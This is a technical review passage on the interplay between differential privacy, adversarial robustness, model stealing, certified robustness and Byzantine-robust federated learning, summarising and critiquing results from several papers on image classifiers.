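Adversarial training may also make the model itself easier to steal. Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022) tested this in *Careful What You Wish For* on models for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. For SVHN, a simulated thief sent the model unrelated photographs from ImageNet, a large general collection, and trained a different type of network on the model's confidence scores, without needing the original training data or the model's design.

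With 15,000 queries, the copy of an ordinary SVHN model was 57% accurate, while the copy of a model trained on adversarial examples with a budget of 0.10 was 65% accurate. At 25,000 queries the figures were 72% and 76%, and at 50,000 they were 84% and 86%. Robustness therefore mainly helps an attacker who can send few queries. Across all three datasets, Khaled and colleagues report that copies of robust models were up to 1.2 times as accurate as copies of ordinary ones, with less than three quarters of the queries.

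These experiments used a mild form of adversarial training. Khaled and colleagues generated adversarial examples, added them to the training set and retrained, instead of generating new examples at every training step. Their robust SVHN models lost no accuracy on unmodified images. The results table probably contains a copying error, because two differently trained models have identical figures, to two decimal places, at both 15,000 and 25,000 queries.

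They found that the copies inherited robustness too, which would give the thief a more valuable model. But their explanation indicates that they made the adversarial examples to fool the original model, not the copy. Such examples are often less effective on another network, so attacks aimed at the copy might succeed much more often.

Waheed and colleagues suggest that adversarial training may increase the risk of a model being copied. They measured fidelity, the share of inputs on which the copy and the original give the same answer, for robust models trained with different budgets, but published no results for ordinary models in that experiment. Their separate experiment on removing outliers from training data does include ordinary models, and the table below shows its figures alongside the others. LFW is a set of face photographs.

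| Dataset | Ordinary model (separate experiment) | Budget 0.01 | Budget 0.03 | Budget 0.05 | Budget 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 99% | 95% | 96% | 97% | 98% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 93% | 92% | 95% | 96% | 96% |
| LFW | 95% | 88% | 89% | 91% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87% | 84% | 79% | 79% | 87% |

Only Fashion-MNIST shows a fairly steady increase over the ordinary model. The LFW figure of nearly 100% comes from a robust model whose accuracy had fallen to 66%, perhaps because it classified almost every photograph the same way. Such a model would be very easy to copy. The two experiments may have used different settings, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little reason to expect adversarial training to make copying easier in general.

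## Training one model to be both private and robust

Adversarial training tends to expose a model's training records, so a developer who needs a robust model but has sensitive data may want to add DP-SGD. The result depends partly on how DP-SGD alone affects robustness, and the main experiments on this have produced conflicting results.

### What private training alone does to robustness

Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020), in *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, trained a small network on MNIST both with DP-SGD (ε below 5) and without it. On unaltered digits, the private model was 96.5% accurate and the ordinary one 99.1%. Under a projected gradient descent attack that could change each pixel by up to a tenth of the brightness range, the private model's accuracy fell to 61% and the ordinary model's to 80%. The private model's lower starting accuracy explains little of this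 gap, because under attack it still classified correctly only 63% of the digits it had originally got right, compared with 81% for the ordinary model.

The private model's decision boundary was also more curved and lay about 15% closer to the average test image. On CIFAR-10 it lay 11% closer, although the published averages contain an error. The average distances to the nearest boundary are listed as 0.178 in a straight line and 0.268 when measured by the largest change to any pixel, but the straight-line distance can't be the smaller of the two.

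The private model was also less accurate than the ordinary one on digits with common distortions that were not designed to fool it, such as blur, rotation and fog. Its accuracy averaged 75%, compared with 91% for the ordinary model. When only the brightness changed, the private model's accuracy was 28% and the ordinary model's was 97%.

Clipping may be part of the cause. In *Augment then Smooth*, Wu, Ghomi and colleagues (2023) measured how steeply the loss on each MNIST test image changes when the pixels change slightly. After training with DP-SGD, a distinct group of images had very steep losses. Wu and colleagues suggest that clipping limits the influence of unusual images, so the model never learns them properly and small changes to them still affect the loss a lot.

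### When DP-SGD hides the gradients

Tursynbek and colleagues found an apparent exception. When they raised the clipping length C, accuracy under strong single-step attacks levelled off, and at a higher level the larger C was. They took this as a setting in which privacy and robustness help each other.

Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, offer a less welcome explanation, known as gradient masking. Attacks such as projected gradient descent follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. If that gradient is zero or numerically unstable, the attack has no useful direction, even when adversarial examples are close by.

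Boenisch and colleagues trained two kinds of network on MNIST. On a private model of one kind, trained with C = 10 and a noise multiplier of 2, the success rate of projected gradient descent levelled off below 100% after about ten steps, which made the model look robust. They then tried the boundary attack, which needs only the model's answers. It starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and moves it towards the original while keeping it misclassified. Within a straight-line distance of 1, this attack fooled the private model on 98.3% of images, the highest rate in the comparison, and the ordinary model on 19.1%.

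The difference comes from its gradients. More of them were exactly zero than in the ordinary model, and the rest were much larger, reaching about 200, while the ordinary model's stayed below 10.

Several results in a robustness test can reveal masking:

- An attack with many steps does no better than one with a single step.
- An attack that ignores gradients beats one that uses them.
- Adversarial examples made on a similar model work better than those made on the model itself.
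- More steps or a larger perturbation budget stop raising the success rate.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.

Masking makes a private model look more robust than it is, so it doesn't undermine the main finding of Tursynbek and colleagues, whose private model looked less robust.

Boenisch and colleagues conclude that private models are generally easier to fool, but their results are mixed at a clipping norm of C = 1. With a noise multiplier of 1.3, the boundary attack succeeded slightly more often against private models than non-private ones within a distance of 1, but less often within a distance of 2 (71% for private against 83% for non-private on one network, and 76% against 79% on the other). Private models were clearly less robust only at larger values of C. Because DP-SGD scales its noise to C, changing C does not change ε, so two models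 with the same privacy guarantee can differ greatly in robustness.

### Same privacy, different robustness

Bu and Zhang (2022), in *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, used this freedom. They froze a network pretrained on unlabelled ImageNet photographs and privately trained only a new final layer on CIFAR-10, with ε = 2. They rescaled every gradient to the same length and varied the step size η, which doesn't affect ε either. Raising η from 1/64 to 1/2 increased accuracy from 89% to 93% but cut accuracy against adversarial perturbations of up to 2/255 from 81% to 27%.

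At 4/255 the gap was wider. A private model tuned for accuracy had a robust accuracy of 0.2%, while one tuned for robustness had 69%. The best non-private model reached 54%. A developer who tunes only for accuracy would pick the fragile private model without noticing the problem.

The results for C and η probably have a common explanation. If C is shorter than every gradient, the DP-SGD update becomes

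θ ← θ − ηC · (1/B) · (Σᵢ gᵢ/‖gᵢ‖ + σz)

where z is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 in every coordinate. Only the product ηC matters, and it sets how far the noise moves the weights at each step. Boenisch and colleagues kept η at 0.05 and raised C from 1 to 10, which made the noise in each step ten times larger. Bu and Zhang raised η. Robustness fell in both cases. Bu and Zhang recommend a small C with a large η, but the two have to be tuned together.

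In a theoretical analysis of a simple image classifier, Xu and Chen (2026, *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*) also found that the noise in DP-SGD reduces robustness. It leaves random patterns in the weights that are unrelated to any class, and an attacker can exploit them. The patterns add an error proportional to √T · d · σₙ, where T is the number of training steps, d the size of the input and σₙ the noise in each update. For a fixed ε, σₙ must grow with √T, so the error grows in proportion to T.

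Bu and Zhang's own theory concerns clipping. When one class is more spread out than the other, its examples produce larger gradients in ordinary training and pull the decision boundary further. Clipping gives every example an equal pull, so the boundary settles elsewhere, and that position is the most robust one possible for some perturbation budget. The theorem covers only a linear classifier that learns a single number, the boundary's offset. It also holds for any offset on the right side of the most accurate one, whether or not training was private, so it shows that clipping can help robustness but not that privacy does.

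Their CIFAR-10 scores are surprisingly high. In the non-private experiment, adversarial training of the final layer alone gave a robust accuracy of 67% at 8/255, compared with 53% for an adversarially trained ResNet-50, a common image network. Features learned without adversarial training are rarely this stable, so it would be worth confirming that the attack changed the pixels and not the features that enter the final layer. The scores show no obvious gradient masking, since attacks with many steps beat a single-step one and robust accuracy fell to about 1% at 16/255, but every attack in that comparison used gradients.

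When Bu and Zhang trained all layers of a network on CelebA faces, the accuracy of both private and ordinary models fell to about 1% under attacks of size 2/255. Neither kind of model had any useful robustness, although Bu and Zhang correctly describe the private ones as almost as robust as the ordinary ones. They had not tuned these models for robustness.

### Private adversarial training

A developer who needs dependable robustness can combine the two training methods directly. Bu, Li and Zhao proposed the simplest version, DP-Adv, in 2021. Each training step works as follows:

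1. Draw a random batch of records.
2. For each record xᵢ, run an attack against the current weights to find a change rᵢ within the budget.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss on the altered record, gᵢ = ∇ℓ(f(xᵢ + rᵢ; θ), yᵢ).
4. Clip gᵢ, add noise to the sum and update the weights, as in ordinary DP-SGD.

The attack in step 2 adds no noise, but ε is the same as for DP-SGD on unaltered records, because rᵢ depends only on record i and the current weights. Removing a person's record therefore removes one clipped gradient, of length at most C, and leaves the others in that step unchanged. Using the current weights adds no privacy loss, because they come from earlier noisy steps that the privacy analysis has already counted.

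This argument has a condition. The altered record may depend on its own original, the weights so far, public data and fresh randomness, but not on anyone else's private record. A developer could break the condition in several ways:

- Batch normalisation, a common network component, rescales each image's internal values using averages over the whole batch. An attack on one image then depends on the others.
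- Some methods fit a single perturbation to the entire dataset.
- Others craft the attack against a second model, which may have had non-private training on the same records.
- Some fast forms of adversarial training start the attack on one image from the perturbation found for another.

Fixing the averages in advance solves the problem with batch normalisation. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) freezes them at their pretraining values.

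When a training step uses several altered copies of a record, the developer should average the copies' gradients and then clip the average. If the algorithm clipped the gradients of K copies separately and added them, one person could shift the sum by up to K times the clipping limit C, and the noise would have to be K times larger to give the same privacy guarantee.

Reviewers of the DP-Adv paper raised a related worry that the many altered versions of each record used over repeated passes through the data might together reveal more than the original would. The objection fails if the condition above holds, because DP-SGD's accounting already counts every step in which a record may take part and allows a different gradient each time. Even an unaltered image produces a new gradient at each step, since the weights have changed.

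To address the objection, Thakkar and colleagues ran a confidence-threshold membership inference attack on private robust models for CIFAR-10 in *Differentially Private and Adversarially Robust Machine Learning*. Within each class, the attack was right about 50% to 52% of the time, close to random guessing. This is weak evidence, since threshold attacks miss many of the records that LiRA finds. Testing each class separately also doesn't show whether many versions of one record leak more together. The mathematical guarantee is a better reason to trust the method.

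Thakkar and colleagues also measured how much accuracy is lost when the two defences are combined. They used a small network without pretraining, with ε = 1 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and ε = 3 for CIFAR-10. Adding privacy to adversarial training cut robust accuracy from 95% to 73% on MNIST, from 77% to 47% on Fashion-MNIST and from 34% to 24% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 drop is just within the 10 points that Szyller and Asokan allow, but the combined model's ordinary accuracy on that dataset was 43%, compared with 55% for private training alone. By Szyller and Asokan's rule, the two defences therefore conflict on all three datasets.

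### Why the combined model learns less well

Hayes, Balle and Kumar (2022), in *Learning to be adversarially robust and differentially private*, studied the two costs in a linear classifier whose classes are separated by a margin M. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, their upper limit on the training loss after t steps is

(1/ηt) · (log t / (M − γ))² + ηdσ²

where γ is the perturbation budget, d the number of input features and σ the standard deviation of the gradient noise. Adversarial training shrinks the margin from M to M − γ. A budget of half the margin therefore makes the left-hand term four times as large, but longer training still reduces it. Private training adds ηdσ², which doesn't shrink with more steps, and for a fixed ε more steps require more noise. The two costs roughly add up. Hayes and colleagues don't claim that their limits are tight.

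A model also has to work on new data. Solutions tend to do this less well if they are sharp, meaning that a small shift in the weights raises the loss a lot. For the same linear classifier, Hayes and colleagues calculate the sharpness of the best solution as

γ / (2‖θ‖)

A larger perturbation budget sharpens the solution directly. Tighter clipping sharpens it indirectly by keeping the weight vector θ short, and halving its length doubles the sharpness. Bu and Zhang's advice to use a small clipping threshold C is consistent with this, because they pair it with a large step size, which lets the weights grow.

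Hayes and colleagues checked this on 2,500 simple MNIST classifiers trained with clipping but no noise, and on another 2,500 trained with full differential privacy. Large budgets and strong privacy were associated with sharp solutions, which in turn were associated with lower test accuracy. But the formula doesn't fully explain the effect of privacy, because noise tends to make the weight vector longer, which should make the solution flatter.

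In a small neural network for MNIST, adding adversarial training to private training modestly reduced accuracy on unaltered digits, from 96.1% to 94.4% at ε = 3.8. Adversarial training improved robust accuracy less in private models than in ordinary ones, and this gap was larger on CIFAR-10. More training data might help. According to Hayes and colleagues, *Robust and Private Learning of Halfspaces* (2020) shows that a linear classifier needs more examples to be both robust and private than to be either alone.

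### Differential privacy for pixels

The mathematics of differential privacy can also protect a model against adversarial examples. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) treat an image as a database and its pixels as the records. Their method, PixelDP, adds noise to the image or to an early layer of the network, which limits how much a small change to the pixels can affect the model's scores.

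Let Aₖ(x) be the noisy score, between 0 and 1, that the model gives class k on image x, and let E denote its average over the noise. If the noise makes A (ε, δ)-differentially private for pixel changes up to size L, then for every such change r,

E[Aₖ(x)] ≤ exp(ε) · E[Aₖ(x + r)] + δ

An attack can therefore push the leading class no lower than (E[Aₖ(x)] − δ) / exp(ε), and can raise a rival class i no higher than exp(ε) · E[Aᵢ(x)] + δ. The answer cannot change if the lower limit for the leader stays above the upper limit for every rival. Rearranging gives the certificate condition:

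E[Aₖ(x)] > exp(2ε) · max over i ≠ k of E[Aᵢ(x)] + (1 + exp(ε)) · δ

Suppose the top class has an average score of 0.80 and the second-highest class 0.15, with δ = 0.01. At ε = 0.5 the right-hand side is about 0.43, so the prediction is certified. At ε = 1 it is about 1.15, which no score can exceed, so the prediction is not certified.

A smaller ε requires more noise. With Gaussian noise added directly to the image, the standard deviation is L · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε. Even L = 0.1, with ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, requires a standard deviation of about a quarter of the brightness range. The model can't compute the averages exactly, so it classifies the image many times with fresh noise and allows for the sampling error.

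Lecuyer and colleagues certified about 60% of predictions as both correct and stable for L = 0.1, on CIFAR-10 and on the much larger ImageNet. This lowered ordinary accuracy by about 9 points. The certified changes are tiny. A change of length 0.1, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, alters each colour value by less than half a step on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

PixelDP and DP-SGD both use ε and δ, but they compare different things. DP-SGD's guarantee compares the models that two slightly different training sets would produce. PixelDP's compares one model's scores on two versions of the same image, for any set S of possible scores:

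Pr[A(x; θ) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[A(x + r; θ) ∈ S] + δ

PixelDP's guarantee has the same weights θ on both sides, so it doesn't protect training records. Its training doesn't clip or hide any record's influence, so a single patient's scan could change the weights a great deal, and noise in later queries doesn't undo that.

DP-SGD does not certify robustness. It adds noise only during training, so the finished model can still change its answer abruptly when a pixel changes. A reader who sees "ε = 1" in a product description would need to know whether it refers to a change in the training data or a change in the input.

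The two guarantees can work together against an attacker who alters both the training data and the input. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* certifies predictions against both changes at once, including for models trained with DP-SGD.

### Adding a certificate to a private model

Randomised smoothing is a later relative of PixelDP. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to many copies of an image and returns the class that the model predicts most often. If the leading class wins a share p₁ of the noisy copies and the next class p₂, no change shorter than

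r = (s/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can alter the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With s = 0.25 and only two classes in contention, certifying a radius of 0.25 requires the model to give the same answer on about 84% of the noisy copies.

A model that has never trained on noisy images will often fail this test. Wu and colleagues therefore add noisy copies to private training. Their method, DP-CERT, makes K altered copies of each record and uses them together with the original, which counts as copy 0:

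θ ← θ − η · (1/B) · [ Σᵢ clip( (1/(K + 1)) · Σⱼ ∇ℓ(f(xᵢⱼ; θ), yᵢ) ) + z ]

The algorithm averages over a record's copies before clipping, so its privacy loss is the same as DP-SGD's. Smoothing at prediction time adds no privacy loss because it uses only the finished model.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained network on CIFAR-10 with ε = 3. With DP-SGD alone, the model was 90% accurate, but smoothing could certify correct answers at a radius of 0.25 for only 3.3% of test images. Adding altered copies of the training images raised this to 44.3% and reduced accuracy without smoothing by only 2 points. At the same radius, certified accuracy rose from 88% to 96% on MNIST and from 53% to 76% on Fashion-MNIST.

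Privacy wasn't the main reason for the poor starting point. The ordinary CIFAR-10 model scored only 9.5%, and on MNIST the DP-SGD model scored higher than the ordinary one (88% against 84%). The comparison lacks a non-private model trained on noisy copies, which would be needed to measure how much privacy lowers these scores.

Copies with plain random noise worked almost as well as adversarial ones, at 41.8% on CIFAR-10, and took much less computation. Adding more copies made little difference. Earlier designs were more complicated. For example, *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* (2019) first trains a private autoencoder to reconstruct the images. Wu and colleagues report up to 2.5 times the certified accuracy of the best earlier method on CIFAR-10, but they took the older results from another paper, and the pretrained networks differed.

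### Accuracy, privacy and robustness side by side

Each arrow in the table goes from the model without differential privacy to the model with it. The attacks and budgets differ between rows, so only the changes within a row are directly comparable. The figures from Wu and colleagues are certified accuracies, which are guaranteed minimums, while the rest are accuracies under particular attacks.

| Study | Data and budget | Training | ε | Accuracy | Robust accuracy |
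|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tursynbek and colleagues | MNIST, 0.1 | ordinary | below 5 | 99% → 97% | 80% → 61% |
| Thakkar and colleagues | MNIST, 0.25 | adversarial | 1 | 99% → 95% | 95% → 73% |
| Thakkar and colleagues | Fashion-MNIST, 0.15 | adversarial | 1 | 86% → 73% | 77% → 47% |
| Thakkar and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | adversarial | 3 | 66% → 43% | 34% → 24% |
| Bu and Zhang | CIFAR-10, 4/255, pretrained | ordinary, tuned for accuracy | 2 | 95% → 93% | 16% → 0.2% |
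| Bu and Zhang | CIFAR-10, 4/255, pretrained | ordinary, tuned for robustness | 2 | 94% → 90% | 54% → 69% |
| Bu and Zhang | CIFAR-10, 8/255, pretrained | adversarial | 2 | 93% → 90% | 67% → 54% |
| Wu and colleagues | CIFAR-10, length 0.25, pretrained | ordinary | 3 | 95% → 90% | 9.5% → 3.3% |
| Wu and colleagues | CIFAR-10, length 0.25, pretrained | with altered copies | 3 | not tested → 88% | not tested → 44% |

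Privacy reduced robustness in every complete comparison except the one using the pretrained model that Bu and Zhang tuned for robustness. That exception is tentative until someone repeats the test with a gradient-free attack on the pixels. The private model's advantage also disappears when both the private and non-private models get adversarial training.

Relaxing the privacy guarantee helps little. When Bu and Zhang raised ε from 2 to 8 in private adversarial training, robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255 rose only from 54% to 58%. Pretraining seems to matter more. At the same perturbation budget, Thakkar and colleagues' small network, which was not pretrained, reached 24% with ε = 3, a weaker guarantee than ε = 2 that should have made training easier. The networks differ in other ways, so pretraining may not account for the whole gap.

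DP-SGD protects only the records used in the private stage, so it gives no protection to people whose photographs were in the pretraining data. Xu and Chen also find that pretraining helps less as the public and private data become less alike. A hospital that starts from a network trained on everyday photographs and fine-tunes it on scans may see a much smaller gain than in these CIFAR-10 results.

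## Private updates and malicious participants in federated learning

A hospital with too few scans to train a good model can use federated learning to train one with other hospitals while each keeps its own data. A central server sends every participant the current model, and each works out how its own data would change the weights. The server then averages these updates, applies the result and starts the next round.

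A participant's update carries information about the records used to compute it, and a server that inspects the update can sometimes reconstruct those records. A participant can also send any update it chooses. If the server takes a plain average over 100 participants, one of them can move the average by 1 by adding 100 to its own update. Researchers call such participants Byzantine, a term that also covers faulty machines. Robustness here means tolerating Byzantine participants, not resisting adversarial examples.

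Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits the influence of a few extreme updates. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each weight. The trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Krum picks the update that lies closest to its nearest neighbours. These rules compare the participants' updates, and they work best when honest updates resemble each other. Encryption prevents this comparison by hiding the updates, and privacy noise makes honest updates less alike.

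### Comparing updates that nobody may see

Secure aggregation lets the server learn only the sum of the updates. In one common design, each pair of participants agrees on a secret random vector, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. Every masked update looks random, but the masks cancel in the sum. If a participant whose honest value is 4 sends 900 instead, the sum is 896 too high and the server can't tell who caused it.

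Participants can in principle use secure multi-party computation to compute any aggregation rule on hidden inputs. They split each number into random-looking shares held by different computers, so that only a large enough group of computers can recover it. Adding hidden numbers takes little work because each computer adds its own shares. Multiplying them requires extra messages, and comparing or sorting them requires many multiplications. The median and the trimmed mean depend on sorting, and Krum needs the distance between every pair of updates.

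Early systems saved work by revealing part of the information. *Giskard* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) describes two examples. BREA, by So and colleagues, computes the distances between hidden updates, then reveals all the distances to the server so that it can finish running Krum. SHARE adds up the updates within random groups in secret and compares the group averages openly. But grouping gives attackers more influence. If ten of 100 participants are malicious and the groups have four members, the attackers could spoil ten of the 25 groups, raising the share of bad inputs from 10% to 40%.

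Secret sharing also creates numerical problems because it usually works with whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit. Participants must round their updates, and a large intermediate result can overflow. In *FORTA*, Shahul and Harshan (2025) criticise So and colleagues' scheme for these problems and propose a modified Krum that works on hidden real numbers.

### Proving that a hidden update is within bounds

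Checking each update separately takes less computation. A participant can attach a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the hidden update is no longer than a limit C and reveals nothing else about it. If all updates pass, replacing one honest update with a malicious one changes the average of n updates by at most 2C/n. Ten attackers among 100 participants could therefore shift the average by up to 0.2C. This shift may still be large relative to the honest average, which can be much shorter than C because honest updates partly cancel out. EIFFeL is a well-known system that adds checks on hidden updates to secure aggregation. Touat and colleagues call its checks heuristic, in contrast to rules such as the median, which have a proven limit on the damage.

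The Giskard system computes an approximate median through a series of yes-or-no comparisons. Suppose all updates to a weight lie between −1 and 1. Each participant first checks whether its value is at most 0. If more than half answer yes, the median is no higher than 0, and the next comparison uses −0.5. Ten comparisons narrow the range to about 0.002. Participants make the comparisons on their own machines and submit a hidden 1 or 0, so the encrypted computation is mostly addition.

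A malicious participant could submit 900 instead of 1. To prevent this, a small committee computes b(1 − b) for each hidden answer b. The result is zero only if b is 0 or 1, and the committee replaces any other answer with 0. Each malicious participant can then change a count by at most one. The committees form a tree that adds up the counts, and the protocol works as long as fewer than a quarter of the participants are malicious.

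Touat and colleagues estimated how much data each step would send. With a tenth of the participants malicious, the busiest participant would handle 392 gigabytes in a network of 1,000 and 1.99 terabytes in a network of a million. At its best, Giskard needed 722 times less data per participant than a design with a single committee. But these totals are for one median with ten questions, which covers a single weight of the model. The amount of data grows in proportion to the number of weights, so for a model with only 1,000 weights, the busiest participant in the larger network would handle about two petabytes per round. Giskard scales well with the number of participants but is far from practical for neural networks.

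### How privacy noise hides a malicious update

The other conflict arises even when the server can see every update. Participants who don't trust the server can add noise to their updates before sending them, an approach called local differential privacy. If the noise has standard deviation σ in each coordinate and the model has d weights, the noise vector has a length of about σ√d. If a model has a million weights and participants clip their updates to length C and set σ = C, the noise is about 1,000 times as long as the longest honest update.

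Two independent noise vectors of this size are almost at right angles, so two honest participants' updates end up about 1,414σ apart. If a malicious participant adds no noise and sends a vector of length 1,000σ in a harmful direction, it is also about 1,414σ from every honest update, so Krum, which uses only distances, has no basis for rejecting it. In an average over 100 participants, this vector shifts the result by 10σ, while the clipped updates of the other 99 shift it by at most about σ. The honest participants' noise changes direction every round and partly averages out over time, but the attacker can push in the same direction every round.

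Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, turned this problem into a formula. The standard proofs for robust rules require the spread of honest updates to be small compared with the length of the true gradient. With privacy noise, the condition becomes

√(V + 8dG² · ln(1.25/δ) / (ε²b²)) / ‖true gradient‖ ≤ k

V is the ordinary variance between honest gradients, G is the maximum gradient length, and b is the number of records in each participant's batch. The limit k depends on the rule and falls as the share of malicious participants rises. A larger model raises the left-hand side because it has more noisy coordinates. A larger batch lowers it because each record has less influence, so it takes less noise to hide.

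For Krum and the median, b has to grow in proportion to √(nd), where n is the number of participants. Minimum-diameter averaging, which averages the group of updates that lie closest together, does better. If f participants are malicious, it can meet the condition only if

f/n ≤ cb / (8√d + cb), with c = ε / √ln(1.25/δ)

Guerraoui and colleagues estimate that ResNet-50, an image network with 25.6 million weights, would need batches of more than 5,000. This estimate is optimistic by their own formula. With ε close to 1 and δ at one in a million, a batch of 5,000 tolerates only about 3% malicious participants, and tolerating 20% requires a batch of about 38,000. This ε covers only one training step, so the total privacy loss over training would be much larger.

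One experiment tested privacy and robustness protections, separately and together, on a phishing-website classifier with only 69 weights. Eleven participants trained it, five of them malicious. In one attack, the malicious participants estimated the average of the honest participants' updates and sent that estimate shifted by 1.5 standard deviations in every coordinate, a change small enough to pass for normal variation. With a batch size of 50, training worked under either protection alone but suffered when the two were combined. The combination worked with a batch size of 500.

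The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a rule that fails it might still resist attacks. Guerraoui and colleagues also prove that for strongly convex losses, which have a single bowl-shaped minimum, the training error after T steps is proportional to d · ln(1/δ) / (Tb²ε²), whichever resilient rule the server uses. But private training has an error that grows with d even when every participant is honest, so the theorem doesn't show how much of the error comes from combining the defences.

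### Separating the three costs

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, separate these costs. In their setting, each of n participants holds m records and fewer than half the participants are malicious. The server follows the protocol but may try to learn private data from the messages it receives. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they prove that the training error of any private and robust method is at least

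d/(ε²nm²) + (f/n) · 1/(ε²m²) + (f/n) · H²

where H measures how much the honest participants' gradients differ. The first term is the cost of privacy when everyone is honest. It grows with the size of the model and falls with the number of participants, whose noise partly averages out. The last term is the cost of robustness without privacy. If honest participants have different data, the server can't reliably tell an unusual one from an attacker, and more records per participant don't help. The middle term is the extra cost of having both protections, and it disappears if nobody is malicious.

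With 100 participants, ten of them malicious, 1,000 records each, ε = 1 and a model of a million weights, the privacy term is 0.01 and the combination term is 0.0000001. For any ε, the privacy term is d/f times the combination term, where d is the number of weights and f is the number of malicious participants. For a large model, the combination therefore adds almost nothing to the privacy term.

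That holds only with a suitable aggregation rule. For the coordinate-wise or geometric median, the guarantee for the middle term is worse by a factor of d, which raises that term to 0.1 in the example, ten times the privacy term. These are upper limits on the error, so the actual loss may be smaller, but they suggest that much of the conflict found in 2021 came from the aggregation rules rather than from combining the defences.

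Allouah and colleagues achieve the lower error with a rule called SMEA, which considers every possible group of n − f updates, finds the direction in which each group varies most, and averages the group whose largest variance is smallest. Attackers who push together increase the variance in one direction, while independent noise spreads over all directions. With 100 participants and ten attackers, however, SMEA would have to examine 17 trillion groups.

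The assumptions are restrictive too. The full lower bound requires ε to be below about 0.007 in the example above, although the middle term needs only ε below 1. The matching guarantee for SMEA assumes gradients of limited length and a strongly convex loss, which neural networks don't have. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues, 2026) points out that even simple quadratic losses break the gradient assumption. It proves that a new method works without either assumption, but tests it only on MNIST.

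The three-term bound covers error on the training data. *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) studies the gap between that error and the error on new data. Under weak privacy, adding noise widens the gap. Once the noise is strong enough to stop malicious participants from detecting whether a single record is present, adding more narrows the gap. This is a limited exception to the conflict, since a model that has learned nothing also has no gap.

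### When privacy limits poisoning

Differential privacy can also work as a defence against malicious data. If no single record can change the model much, an attacker who controls a few records can't either. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, made this precise. Let J be the attacker's expected cost, such as the squared distance between the trained model and the one the attacker wants. If the attacker changes k records and δ = 0, then

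J(poisoned data) ≥ exp(−kε) · J(clean data)

To divide the cost by τ, an attacker must therefore change at least ln(τ)/ε records. The table gives these minimums, rounded up.

| ε | To halve the cost | To cut it to a tenth | To cut it to a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 records | 24 records | 47 records |
| 1 | 1 record | 3 records | 5 records |
| 3 | 1 record | 1 record | 2 records |

The theorem offers almost no protection at ε = 3, the value used in many of the experiments on watermarks and adversarial training. A positive δ weakens the guarantee further. With ε = 0.1, δ = 10⁻⁵ and a cost that starts at half its maximum, the guarantee disappears after 86 records.

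Actual attacks needed more records than the theorem requires. On a set of 317 artificial data points with ε = 0.1, changing ten points left the attacker's cost at 3.43, while changing all of them reduced it to 1.20. In another test, Ma and colleagues changed 100 of the 1,598 training records for a private wine-rating model with ε = 1, which pushed its rating of a poor wine towards a high score. Both tests used small linear models trained in one place. Private training may protect better than the theorem shows, or stronger attacks may exist. The later finding that DP-SGD can block backdoors in image classifiers, which also explains some of its damage to watermarks, is consistent with the first explanation.

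In federated learning, the protection depends on what ε covers. If ε covers single records, a malicious hospital with 1,000 records counts as k = 1,000 and the guarantee is useless. If ε covers everything a participant contributes, k is the number of malicious participants.

The theorem also assumes that the poisoned data goes through the private algorithm, but a malicious participant who is supposed to clip its own update and add noise can skip both steps. This explains why the results seem to conflict. Allouah and colleagues cite work showing that privacy and robustness reinforce each other when participants trust the server, which can do the clipping and add the noise itself. They also cite a result that local privacy and robustness don't interfere with each other if attackers can corrupt their data but not the noisy message.

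### Adding the noise later

The obvious remedy is to check the updates before adding noise, but without a trusted server this requires cryptography. Participants can prove that their hidden, noise-free updates are within bounds and then jointly add noise to the hidden total, as DP-BREM+ does. Checking first matters because a bound on noisy updates would have to allow a length of at least 1,000σ in the earlier example. According to Touat and colleagues, each participant's communication in DP-BREM+ grows with the size of the model, the number of participants and the number of attackers the method must tolerate, so it suits only small groups of organisations.

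Giskard adds noise to its hidden counts. Touat and colleagues tested how this affects accuracy by simulating the protocol without encryption. The simulation had 11,850 participants, 24% of them malicious, training a model to recognise handwritten characters. When the attackers reversed the sign of their updates, Giskard reached about 91% accuracy at ε = 10, while methods with local noise reached about 35%. Under a stronger attack at ε = 100, Giskard reached 63% and the better of the two local-noise methods reached 16%.

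The noise still grows with the size of the model. Its variance in each count is K/(2ρ), where K is the number of rounds times the number of weights times the number of questions, and ρ is another measure of privacy loss. At ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁵, ρ is about 1.55. A model with 100,000 weights, trained for 100 rounds with ten questions each, would need noise with a standard deviation of about 5,700 in every count. That is nearly half the number of participants in the experiment, so the published accuracies probably come from a much smaller model or much shorter training.

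The median is also a weak rule when participants' data differ. In one MNIST test without privacy noise, about half the participants had at least three quarters of their images from a single digit. Under attack, the model reached 18% accuracy with Giskard's median and 97% with a rule called CAF.

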